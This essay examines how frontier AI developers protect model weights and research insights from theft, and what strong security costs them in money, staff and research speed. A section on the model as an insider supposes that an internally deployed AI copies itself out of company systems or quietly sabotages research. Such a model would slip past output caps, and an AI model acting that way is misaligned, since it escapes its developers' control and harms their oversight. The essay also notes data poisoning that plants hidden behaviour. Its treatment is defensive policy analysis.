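# Securing frontier AI when security is costly and rivals are racing

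## What is being protected, and from whom

Frontier AI security is the protection of the most capable AI models, and the know-how behind them, against theft and tampering. Frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability, face many calls to improve their security. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that the United States should treat their laboratories as strategic national assets. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). But a company that tightens its security spends money and staff time and slows its research, while much of the benefit goes to people outside it, especially those a thief could harm with a stolen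 model.

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Competition can make such harms worse through a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its standard because the others do or might, until all are worse off than they would be under a common higher standard. Developers' promises so far are mostly in frontier safety policies, published documents that set out which protections a developer will apply as its models become more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025, and most risk management of this kind is still voluntary.

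### What a thief would want

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model works. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The standard account of how to protect them is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation that interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

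RAND chose to study weights because they contain the results of all the expensive work that goes into a model. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and the research. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The thief can also remove the developer's safeguards. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research nonprofit Palisade, says his group removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released openly, for a few hundred dollars.

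The same concentration makes weights the easiest asset to protect. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them out of its network. It can also keep every copy on a small number of servers. Hardly anyone who uses a model needs to read the weights, because users and programs just send in text and get text back. The company can therefore put the weights behind an interface that answers queries but does not allow copying.

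None of this holds for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's framework to them. It notes that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Its example of a theft is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had obtained this method before publication could have improved every model he trained from then on, though he would have had no model to run. He would have needed chips, data and good engineers, so fewer thieves could benefit directly, but a poorly equipped thief could still sell the idea to someone better equipped.

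Some of the most valuable insights are tiny. Participants in the workshop behind that study thought the core idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked in a conversation at a party. Because insights sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, the participants worried most about human intelligence work, such as bribery, planted job candidates and friendly strangers at conferences. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it reasonable for a company to protect its weights more strongly than its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

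A third target is the internally deployed model, one that the company uses inside its own walls and that is often more capable or less restricted than anything it sells. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) lists several sorts:

- models built for internal work such as AI research or monitoring other models;
- "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing;
- "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour;
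- versions tuned for sensitive fields such as hacking or biology.

Here the thief still takes weights, but from a model whose safeguards have already been removed or whose dangerous skills have been strengthened. The company may never fully evaluate some of these models because it doesn't intend to release them, so it might not know how bad the loss was.

Attackers may try to sabotage AI developers as well as steal from them. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, expects sabotage to matter more as AI systems take over AI research, since a developer that loses a few weeks at the wrong moment might never catch up. An attacker could corrupt training data or the model itself, perhaps so gradually that it looks like ordinary underperformance. Cruder attacks are also possible. TIME's *Exclusive Report* (2025) covers a study by Gladstone AI, a consultancy to the US government, which claims that an attack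 costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The consultancy redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check the claim. RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, so a developer that scores high on its scale could still be vulnerable to sabotage.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers by the resources behind a single operation and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, and the table summarizes them.

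| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who fire at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opening | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Up to $1 million |
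| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | About 100 specialists, one year, with state backing | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | About 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

An SL5-class operation takes ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an SL4-class one, but the same attacker can run both. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year, and they reserve SL5-class operations for a handful of targets. Ladish says SL4 might be enough for a company ranked 400th on China's list of priorities. He expects the top AI companies to rank much higher, and therefore thinks they need SL5.

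RAND listed 38 ways of reaching the weights, from phishing to armed break-in, and had experts score how feasible each one is for each class of attacker. In a May 2024 press release, RAND estimated that an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state has more than an 80 percent chance. RAND places each defence at the lowest security level whose attacker could plausibly use the method it blocks. Among many other measures, SL2 requires that weights stay on servers and off laptops, SL3 adds restricted interfaces to the weights and a programme against insider threats, SL4 adds limits on output built into hardware, and SL5 adds a completely isolated network. Each level includes everything below it. Strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another, so perfect encryption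 is no help if a forgotten second copy sits on an unsecured machine.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND defined SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one.

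### The model as an insider

Employees count as SL3 attackers because they start with inside access, which the model also has. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists as a risk an internally deployed model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. Thiergart wants developers to treat AI models as a new type of insider that may act with more autonomy than any security programme has had to handle.

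Many of the measures that stop a human thief would also hinder such a model. The weights take up the same number of terabytes whoever sends them, so a cap on outgoing data works against both. So do narrow interfaces, monitoring and a rule that two people must approve any sensitive step.

The overlap is only partial, though. A company can screen job applicants and threaten employees with prosecution, but it has no tested equivalent for a model. Some models also need wide access to be useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show users material from compartments they are not authorized to enter. A cap on outgoing data would miss a model that covertly sabotaged the company's research, because the model would not have to move any weights. Thiergart argues for containment as a way to gain time, since she does not believe it could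 hold a superhuman system indefinitely.

### Where developers stand

In February 2024 Ladish placed most AI companies between SL2 and SL3, which he called an informed guess. He had worked on Anthropic's security until 2022, when the team consisted of two part-time staff, and had since talked with some of RAND's researchers, but he was judging from outside. RAND's findings that spring were consistent with his estimate. Its press release listed seven priorities, including gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. None was in wide use, and RAND thought all of them feasible within a year.

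Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group that prepares for SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few had perhaps begun on SL4 and some were far lower. She also said that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' laptops. By RAND's benchmark, a company where that happens has not finished SL2, so her estimate may have been too high for some developers.

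*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier developers in 2026 as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. Its evidence is mixed and mostly about Anthropic. The company's February 2026 risk report describes one SL4 measure, which allows machines to run only approved programs, and a cap on outgoing data that is enforced through the network, whereas SL4 calls for hardware. As evidence of weaker security, the essay cites a series of lapses at Anthropic that spring. It does not go through RAND's measures one by one. Because the levels are cumulative, a company can have some SL4 measures and still fall short of SL3.

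The latest assessment is slightly less favourable. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below, citing two people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify the report. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times under her own name that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic conceded in an August 2026 risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading developer had reached the level required. This admission probably deserves the most weight, because a company gains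 little by making it and because SL3 includes stopping insiders.

So "roughly SL3, perhaps a little under" is a fair reading for those two companies, the only ones the December ratings cover. Compared with Ladish's guess, it suggests a gain of less than one level in almost three years, though different people made the two judgements and neither is based on a published audit. A stricter test has only recently become possible. RAND designed its 2024 benchmarks as guidance and said they were not a compliance standard. In August 2026 it published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which lists 262 specific controls against 31 likely methods of attack. An outside assessor could check a company against that list, and RAND considers it feasible to put the controls in place in steps within six to twelve months.

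It is hard to say whether anyone has already used the gap. The Israeli news site ynet points out in *Concern in the US* (2026) that the December report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. This is weak reassurance, because most advanced intrusions go on for years before anybody discovers them, according to RAND. Several of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected a theft of weights had already happened.

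## What strong security costs a developer

Security becomes much more burdensome above SL3. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it, and SL5 to force companies to rethink how they build data centres. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe what SL5 would involve. They wrote this draft for the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that Thiergart co-leads, with help from about a hundred engineers and security specialists, some of whom work for frontier developers.

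Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft, published in March 2026, covers only the measures that take years to prepare. SL5 would also require many others, including most of the controls in existing high-security standards, so it would cost more than implementing the draft alone. The draft mainly protects the "covered model", meaning any model that the company itself decides needs SL5.

### What a researcher could no longer do

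All work on covered models would move to a network with no connection to the outside world. Researchers could not look up a paper on the web, download a software library or ask an outside AI service for help. They also could not log in from home, because every machine with a path to protected information would have to be in a hardened room. The company could still run several offices on the network if each met the same rules and two encryption devices from different makers protected every link between them.

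The company also could not sell access to a covered model over the internet, because no part of the network is open to the public. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its own research, which would gain more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. RAND's 2024 benchmark made an exception for models in commercial use, but RAND thought companies would need further research and special hardware before they could serve customers at SL5. Until then, a company that depends on sales would have to sell other models.

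The network contains weight enclaves, small isolated zones that are the only places where anyone can use a covered model's weights. Training and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, must therefore happen there. The draft bans interactive coding in an enclave. Every program must pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it runs, and the chips reject unsigned code.

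Researchers often type a few lines of code, look at the result and try something else. To see what happens when she switches off one part of a model, a researcher using an enclave would have to write the whole experiment in advance, submit it and wait. If the result gave her a new idea, she would have to submit again. RAND noted in 2024 that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users full access to the weights, which breaks even the SL3 rules.

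The size of this loss depends on how long the checks take, and the draft sets no time for them. The loss would be small if automated tests could clear a program in minutes, but a researcher might get only one attempt a day if a person had to read every line. The draft does allow quick experiments outside the enclaves, where people and AI systems can use confined machines with few privileges to run code that has not passed full human review. Those experiments can send questions to a covered model but cannot access its weights, and a cap on outgoing data limits the answers they get back. To stay under the cap, Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, which would remove a record useful for understanding why the model gave that answer.

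Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights or on the keys that protect them, and for operations on the weights, at least one of the two must hold the company's highest clearance. A researcher could no longer move a saved copy of a model without someone else's approval. Getting approval takes a few minutes during office hours, but longer when a training run fails at night and the second person is asleep. RAND's SL5 benchmark makes emergencies harder still to handle, because staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, and there is no way to recover a lost encryption key.

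The rooms follow the US intelligence agencies' rules for handling top-level secrets. They have no windows, and their walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles speech and blocks radio signals. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones have to stay outside, so a researcher could not carry her phone or hold a video call with a colleague at another site. She would enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following her in.

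Two authorized people must be present in these rooms at all times, and anyone without the top clearance, including staff just one tier lower, needs a top-cleared escort for the whole visit. The escort rule may be the most expensive in the draft, because the network can only be accessed from inside these rooms. Anyone who uses it daily therefore needs either the top clearance or a constant escort. Yet the draft describes the top tier as a role for custodians of the weights, which sounds like a small group. A company with several hundred researchers would have to clear most of them to a level apparently meant for a few, or pay for a large number of escorts.

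The clearances come in five tiers, called SenL-1 to SenL-5. Staff in every tier fill in a private version of the SF-86, the US government's form for security clearances. The SF-86 asks about debts, gambling, past romantic relationships and foreign contacts, among other things, according to Jeffrey Ladish. From the third tier up, staff have to report contacts with foreigners and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they also have to give notice of travel. The fifth adds intensive monitoring and restrictions that continue after the person leaves the company. The company repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months, most often for the top tier. It would also hold files valuable to any foreign intelligence service. Ladish says Chinese state hackers stole 22 million such records from the US government.

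Everything a model might take in, from training data and code to images and prompts, has to wait in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools search it for attacks such as poisoned data, which can plant hidden behaviour in a model that trains on it. People then review what the tools flag, or a sample of it. A researcher who found a useful dataset in the morning could not count on using it that afternoon. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so for now a company would accept the full delay and get only partial protection. They ask companies to invest in better detectors.

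### Training across several sites

One restriction could limit what a company can train. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. A "facility" might include a campus, since the draft has rules for protected cables between nearby buildings, but it does not include data centres in different states.

When several sites train one model together, each site calculates how the weights should change from the data it has processed. These proposed changes, called gradients, contain about one number per weight, so a full set is roughly as large as the model. In ordinary training, the sites exchange gradients thousands of times or more to keep working on the same model.

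A weight enclave has to block traffic of this size, because a channel that can carry a model's worth of data out can also carry out the model. If the cap allowed 1 percent of the model's size to leave per year, an example RAND gives, a single uncompressed exchange of gradients would take a hundred years. Even if the company compressed the gradients a thousandfold, a few thousand exchanges would still add up to more data than the model itself.

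Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a company could do reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, at several sites and have the gradients carried between them once a day. They also ask whether a long-distance network link, even with several encryption devices in a row, could ever be safe enough against a state attacker to use instead. They don't settle whether either method would work, and they invite proposals. If neither does, a company at SL5 would have to fit each training run into one facility, however much electricity the run needs.

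### Money and research speed

For strong security, a developer would have to pay for shielded buildings, guards, escorts, special chips and a much bigger security team. RAND's SL5 also calls for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's or AI division's total budget.

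This number is not very reliable. Ladish himself said he had no well-calibrated estimate, and he did not say whether he meant a third of one year's budget or of every year's. He also made the guess two years before anyone had drafted an SL5 standard. Security's share of the budget would also change as the budget does. The cost of vetting depends on how many people a company employs, so its share shrinks if spending on computers grows faster than the staff, but the total cost of shielded racks and special chips rises with every computer the company adds.

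Even if Ladish is right, the money might not be the worst part. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold per year. If SL5 took a third of a company's budget and its computing power fell by the same share, the delay would be fairly short, because the company would have as much computing power as an otherwise equal rival had three months earlier. (A rival with 1.5 times the computing power is ln 1.5 / ln 5, or about 0.25, years ahead.)

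Slower work is different because the delay keeps growing. If the rules made a team work at two thirds of its former speed, the team would be four months behind after one year and eight months behind after two. The two-thirds figure is an illustration, and Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the slowdown. Because the delay grows, a developer might object more to the ban on interactive coding than to the price of a shielded building.

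The slowdown would also depend on who does the research. Thiergart and colleagues expect covered models to design and run many of the experiments themselves, on the confined machines outside the enclaves. If that happens, burdens on people, such as windowless rooms and escorts, would matter less to the pace of research. Code signing and limits on data would matter at least as much as before, since AI systems could produce experiments much faster than people can review them.

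### Hiring and morale

A company at SL5 would ask its staff to accept restrictions that few technology workers face now, and many of them could get jobs with fewer rules elsewhere. New employees would also be less useful at first, because they could have only provisional access, under extra controls, until their vetting was complete.

Strong security might make some people hard to hire. The draft leaves open how a company should screen staff who are not US citizens or who work in foreign offices. A researcher who grew up abroad may have dozens of foreign contacts to report, most of them relatives and old classmates. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure how much monitoring the law permits in states with strict privacy rules, such as California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. They do not estimate how many people would turn down or leave a job with these security measures.

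### Sharing ideas

Locking up the weights leaves most employees free to talk to each other as before. But researchers have to exchange algorithmic insights to do their jobs, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security at the top two levels to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights.

They use a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, which adds to the measures for protecting weights. The first two levels impose little burden. At ISL2, for example, teams share sensitive research only with the people who need it, without any formal system. ISL3 formalises this with compartments that have code names, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements. Staff can't use their own devices for research, and the company controls copying and screenshots. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that defence contractors already follow similar rules.

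ISL4 restricts employees' private lives as well as their work. Staff must report relationships and follow strict rules about foreign travel, and the company reviews what they publish. They must also take holidays, partly so that whoever covers for them might notice something odd. ISL4 forbids AI coding assistants that run on somebody else's computers, which would be a serious loss for programmers who now depend on them. At ISL5, nobody may work on protected insights from home, and the benchmark includes on-site living quarters.

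At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, a rule that would probably damage research more than any other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this particularly challenging because AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. If the person who knows about a new way to filter data cannot hear about a new model design, nobody may notice that the two work well together. Two teams might also spend months on the same dead end, because knowledge of what does not work is valuable and would be kept secret too.

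Among 100 researchers, 4,950 pairs could exchange an idea. Dividing them into five sealed compartments of 20 leaves only 950 pairs, which rules out about four in five possible conversations about protected work. Most of those conversations would never have led to anything, and the company could reduce the loss by putting people who need each other in the same compartment. But it would have to know in advance who they are, and new ideas often come from combinations that nobody planned.

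The benefit to the company varies widely because, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some insights stay valuable for years while others give an advantage for only a few weeks. It makes little sense to split up a research team to protect an insight that rivals will soon find for themselves. Protecting the weights at SL4 and the insights at only ISL2 would avoid most of the loss of collaboration, but it would leave the insights vulnerable to insiders and organised criminals.

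### Lead time

Some security measures require work years before they provide protection. Shielded buildings need specialised construction and accreditation. Secure chips take even longer, because the maker has to include the security features in the design before production starts. The draft calls for AI chips that can shut out the computer they are attached to, in case an attacker has taken it over. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not fully meet this requirement, because they depend on that computer's main processor to keep their memory isolated. Developers therefore have to press chipmakers for these features while the next chips are still being designed.

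In a talk before RAND's full report came out, Ladish said RAND's work suggested that some of the research and development for SL5 might take as long as five years, though he added that he did not know enough to judge the figure himself. The full report is vaguer, concluding that some of the efforts "may require years to implement". Five years from his talk would be early 2029. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. That date only weakly supports the five-year figure, because it is a goal and depends on companies starting the slow preparations now.

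A company that starts work on SL5 now risks wasting money, because it may never need SL5 and a building designed around today's models may not suit later ones. If it waits until the need is obvious, it can't recover the lost years. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. RAND's 2024 report, on which Nevo was first author, had already concluded that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to put every SL5 measure in place.

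### The comparison with government secrecy

Much of the SL5 draft comes from the US government's rules for classified work, which shows that organisations can work this way. But a company that copies the rooms and paperwork doesn't get the powers of a state, so it could take on most of the burdens of government secrecy and get less security in return. Its investigators can use only sources that are legally open to private parties, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. They also ask whether a certificate for the company's rooms means much when its own security chief or site manager would issue it. The strongest encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors.

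Government secrecy also fails sometimes. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the designs and other intellectual property for the F-35 fighter, according to Ladish, and China still stole many of the plans. The hackers broke into some of the less secure companies on the project and used them to reach others. To prevent this, the SL5 draft requires suppliers, and their own suppliers, to accept the same security requirements in their contracts. That makes sense, but it also spreads the costs to many more companies, which will presumably charge for them.

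### What the experts dispute

RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. For example, some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access to a few dozen at most. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unrealistic or unjustified. RAND's looser SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights if the output is capped, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Safer software for working with the weights would partly ease this dispute, because fewer people would need direct access.

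The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were divided partly by profession. Those from intelligence mostly considered shielded rooms and soundproofing essential against a state, whereas some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted these were necessary or worth the money. Each group may be generalising from the attacks it has seen. Intelligence officers know about eavesdropping operations that never become public, but they have spent their careers in organisations that do not have to make a profit.

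The participants disagreed less about the costs themselves. Those who wanted the strict measures generally accepted that they would be very expensive, and those who complained about the expense generally accepted that the measures were needed for security. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets are worth the disruption. Unfortunately, only one of the twenty participants had expertise in AI research, and most of the others worked in security or intelligence. They were better placed to judge how a spy would get in than how much the measures to stop him would slow a research team.

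## Why proposals that ignore these costs stall

Theo Bearman warns in *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) that "proposals that ignore implementation costs will lead to further inertia", meaning that organisations will keep their present systems and habits even when they agree that a change would be good. Implementation costs here include everything a security measure takes from a company, such as money, staff time, research speed and convenience. The article appeared in The Attack Surface, a newsletter from security researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

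In May 2026 he saw no sign that the government would force developers to act and strong incentives for them to do little or nothing, so he argued that better security depends on companies choosing it and their staff putting up with it. He wants companies to survey their staff about what they would like from a more secure workplace and how new rules would change their work. He would start with the riskiest internal models. But he gives no example of a proposal that stalled because its designers ignored the costs, and most of the relevant evidence comes from research on ordinary workplaces.

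That research helps explain four ways a proposal can fail. People can refuse it, postpone it, adopt a weaker version, or adopt it on paper and then work around it.

### Refusal

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that internet users were behaving rationally when they ignored security advice, because following it was more of a burden to them than the harm it prevented. Many experts had thought users were lazy or didn't understand the danger.

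Suppose an attack does harm H to each victim, and a piece of advice lowers a user's yearly chance of falling victim by Δp. Following the advice is worthwhile only if the burden on the user is less than Δp × H per year. If the attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, then even perfect protection is worth only six minutes a year to the average user, or about one second a day. Herley estimated that phishing, in which criminals lure people to fake websites, cost the average American internet user 33 cents a year. A minimum-wage worker earned that in less than three minutes, which is less time than it takes to learn to recognise fake web addresses.

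These calculations are rough, and they concern consumers, whose banks usually refund their losses. The theft of a frontier model might do so much harm that Δp × H would be large even for a tiny Δp, so Herley's test could justify some very burdensome measures. However, the test adds up the burdens and benefits for everybody. A researcher who waits an hour for a code check loses that hour herself, while the benefit is spread across her company and the public. She therefore has a reason to resist a measure even when its total benefit exceeds its total burden.

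Engineers who object to security measures may be able to leave, which gives their objections more weight. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert near the data centres, because none of them want to. She also thought that US security clearances take too long for the industry and that the extreme compartmentalisation of government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She co-leads the effort to prepare for SL5, so she has no obvious motive to exaggerate these obstacles.

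### Postponement

Proposals often stall without anyone refusing them, because a company can agree to a measure and keep finding something more urgent to do. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) gives some insight into this kind of choice from a survey of 1,256 employees of a large energy company. In one scenario, a group had to share many files before a deadline, but some members lacked permission to open them, and setting up access would take about a week. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6 percent, was to email the restricted files to the whole group, even though the people who chose it rated it the second riskiest option.

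In their written comments, most respondents described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and severe, and the security risk as only potential. A manager at an AI company faces a similar comparison when a security project would delay a training run. The delay is certain, but a theft might never happen. The comparison will look much the same next month, so she can keep postponing the project without deciding against it.

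Security commitments are easier to put off when they have no date. OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached "Critical" capability or that OpenAI expects to reach it, even if the company never releases those models. Bearman complains that details of which security measures would apply, and when, are vague or missing. He finds the same lack of detail across the industry for higher-risk models in general.

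### Weaker versions

Companies may also adopt only part of a measure. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) describes an interview study of software signing with 18 senior security practitioners at 13 organisations. Signing uses cryptography to show who made a program and that nobody has altered it since. Regulators and industry bodies increasingly require it, yet adoption remains uneven. The SL5 draft's ban on unsigned code in weight enclaves would be much stricter than ordinary signing rules.

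A weaker version of a security measure is sometimes the right choice. A cap on outgoing data enforced through a company's network protects less than one built into hardware, but the company can have it years earlier. However, the weaker version may leave out an important attacker while the company still appears to meet its security standard. In 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its own standard required it to stop.

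### Workarounds

Rules that are adopted but not followed have attracted the most research. In an early study from 1999, which Herley builds on, Adams and Sasse collected 139 questionnaires about passwords, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down. One employee said he did so because he had to change his password every month. Another blamed constant changes for simple, easily guessed passwords, so a rule meant to make passwords safer could make them less safe.

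Adams and Sasse also described a vicious circle. Security departments saw the workarounds, concluded that users were careless and imposed stricter rules. The stricter rules took more effort to follow, so people had more reason to get around them.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) offered a more general explanation in *The Compliance Budget*. They interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations and found that people weigh the burdens and benefits of compliance for themselves, along with those they think it has for the organisation. The "compliance budget" is the limited effort a person will spend on security before cutting corners. According to slides on the idea, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and the load accumulates from task to task.

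This explains how rules that are each reasonable can fail together. If a researcher will tolerate 20 minutes of security work a day, four rules that take five minutes each just fit. If the company adds a fifth, she will neglect something, and it may well be the rule that matters most. A measure with a small benefit can therefore make the company less secure overall. Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest this mechanism, but not to show how much security work a typical person will tolerate.

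Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse later found many workarounds in interviews with 126 employees at the energy company. Half shared passwords so that colleagues could get into systems quickly, because changing the permissions "would take ages". Some managers accepted this, and said that people who joined a project used somebody else's login until their own access came through. Fifty-three percent had put data they considered sensitive on their own unencrypted USB drives. In some cases employees could not have complied, because the encrypted drives the company issued were too small for the files.

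Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, studied employees who broke the rules but still tried to be careful. Of 118 interviewees at a large multinational, 108 said they took steps to protect information. When they thought they could not follow an official rule, some invented a substitute that security staff and senior managers usually couldn't see. At the energy company, for example, some employees said they wiped their private USB drives straight after use, but they didn't realise that others can easily recover deleted data.

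The 2013 and 2014 papers seem to draw on largely the same interviews, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. The interviewees also volunteered in response to a company newsletter, which may have attracted people with strong views about security. Newer evidence points the same way but isn't much stronger. *When technology is not enough* (2025) reports 30 interviews in two countries at a safety-critical industrial organisation, where staff in one country named workload and deadlines among their difficulties with security. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of the field, concludes with moderate confidence that workload and conflicting rules materially affect security. It notes that the studies rely on self-reports, use small samples and may not apply to other workplaces.

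Unlike an energy company, an AI company at SL5 would enforce much of its security through technical controls that do not depend on anyone's willingness to comply. A researcher cannot run unsigned code on a chip that rejects it, or carry files home from a room that is closed to her devices. Such controls would prevent many of the workarounds in these studies.

Other SL5 measures still depend on people's judgement. The second person who has to approve an operation on the weights might approve every request within seconds. Reviewers with a long queue of flagged training data might barely look at it. Researchers in separate compartments could discuss their work over dinner. The company's leaders, unlike ordinary staff, could avoid the whole burden by concluding that this year's model doesn't need SL5, because the draft lets the company decide which models it covers.

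Monitoring could catch some of this, but people may evade monitoring too. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) studies how workers resist workplace surveillance, using Reddit posts and interviews with some of the people who wrote them. People who post about surveillance probably dislike it more than most, so the study is weak evidence of how common evasion is. An AI company's staff would also be harder to monitor because they are unusually good with computers.

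### Where the inertia comes from

An AI company's tools and habits are built around many people having access. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* points out that the paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had 31 authors, and that each developer has a laptop and needs some access to the models. To restrict this access, a company has to change the tools and routines that its researchers use every day. Thiergart thinks SL5 would require radically simpler systems, because every extra component gives an attacker another way in. Simplifying a system that hundreds of people depend on takes a long time, and for most of that time the researchers' work is disrupted while the protection is still unfinished.

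Security staff may also lack the authority to make the changes. They can write a rule that takes up researchers' time, but they usually don't set researchers' deadlines or decide their promotions. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse concluded that organisations set high targets for both productivity and security, leave employees to resolve the conflict, and then reward productivity. Hielscher, Schöps and colleagues (2023) interviewed security managers for *Lacking the Tools and Support to Fix Friction* and found them poorly equipped to remove the obstacles that security creates for other employees' work.

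Some security chiefs may not see these obstacles as their problem. Hielscher, Menges and colleagues (2023) held five workshops with 30 security chiefs in Switzerland over eight months. The title of their study quotes the view that employees who don't accept the time security takes "are not aware enough". A security chief who believes this will order more training, even if employees already know the rule and break it to meet a deadline. *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (Hielscher and Parkin, 2024) reports that organisations spend billions of dollars a year on security awareness campaigns. In CASA's press release about the workshops, *The Dilemma of IT Security Officers*, the psychologist Annette Kluge calls for company leaders and security chiefs to work together to find and remove obstacles. These studies all concern ordinary organisations and don't show how much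 authority the security chief has at a frontier developer.

It is also hard to show what security has achieved. When a defence works, usually nothing happens, just as when nobody attacks. One manager told Adams and Sasse that he did not think hacking was a problem, because he had "no visibility" of it. Herley knew of no evidence that a browser warning about a faulty security certificate had ever saved a user from harm. At an AI company, even a failed defence can look successful for years, because thefts of this kind often go undiscovered.

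The costs of security are much easier to notice than the benefits. If a new check takes ten minutes a day from each of 1,000 researchers, the company loses about 167 hours of research a day, the equivalent of 21 full-time employees. The researchers can all complain about the check from experience, while the security chief can only answer with an estimate of a risk.

### Is cost an excuse?

A company that doesn't want to improve its security can always say the proposals are unrealistic. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the company knows far more than they do about how its researchers work. A staff survey wouldn't fully solve the problem, since the people answering it would have to live with the rules.

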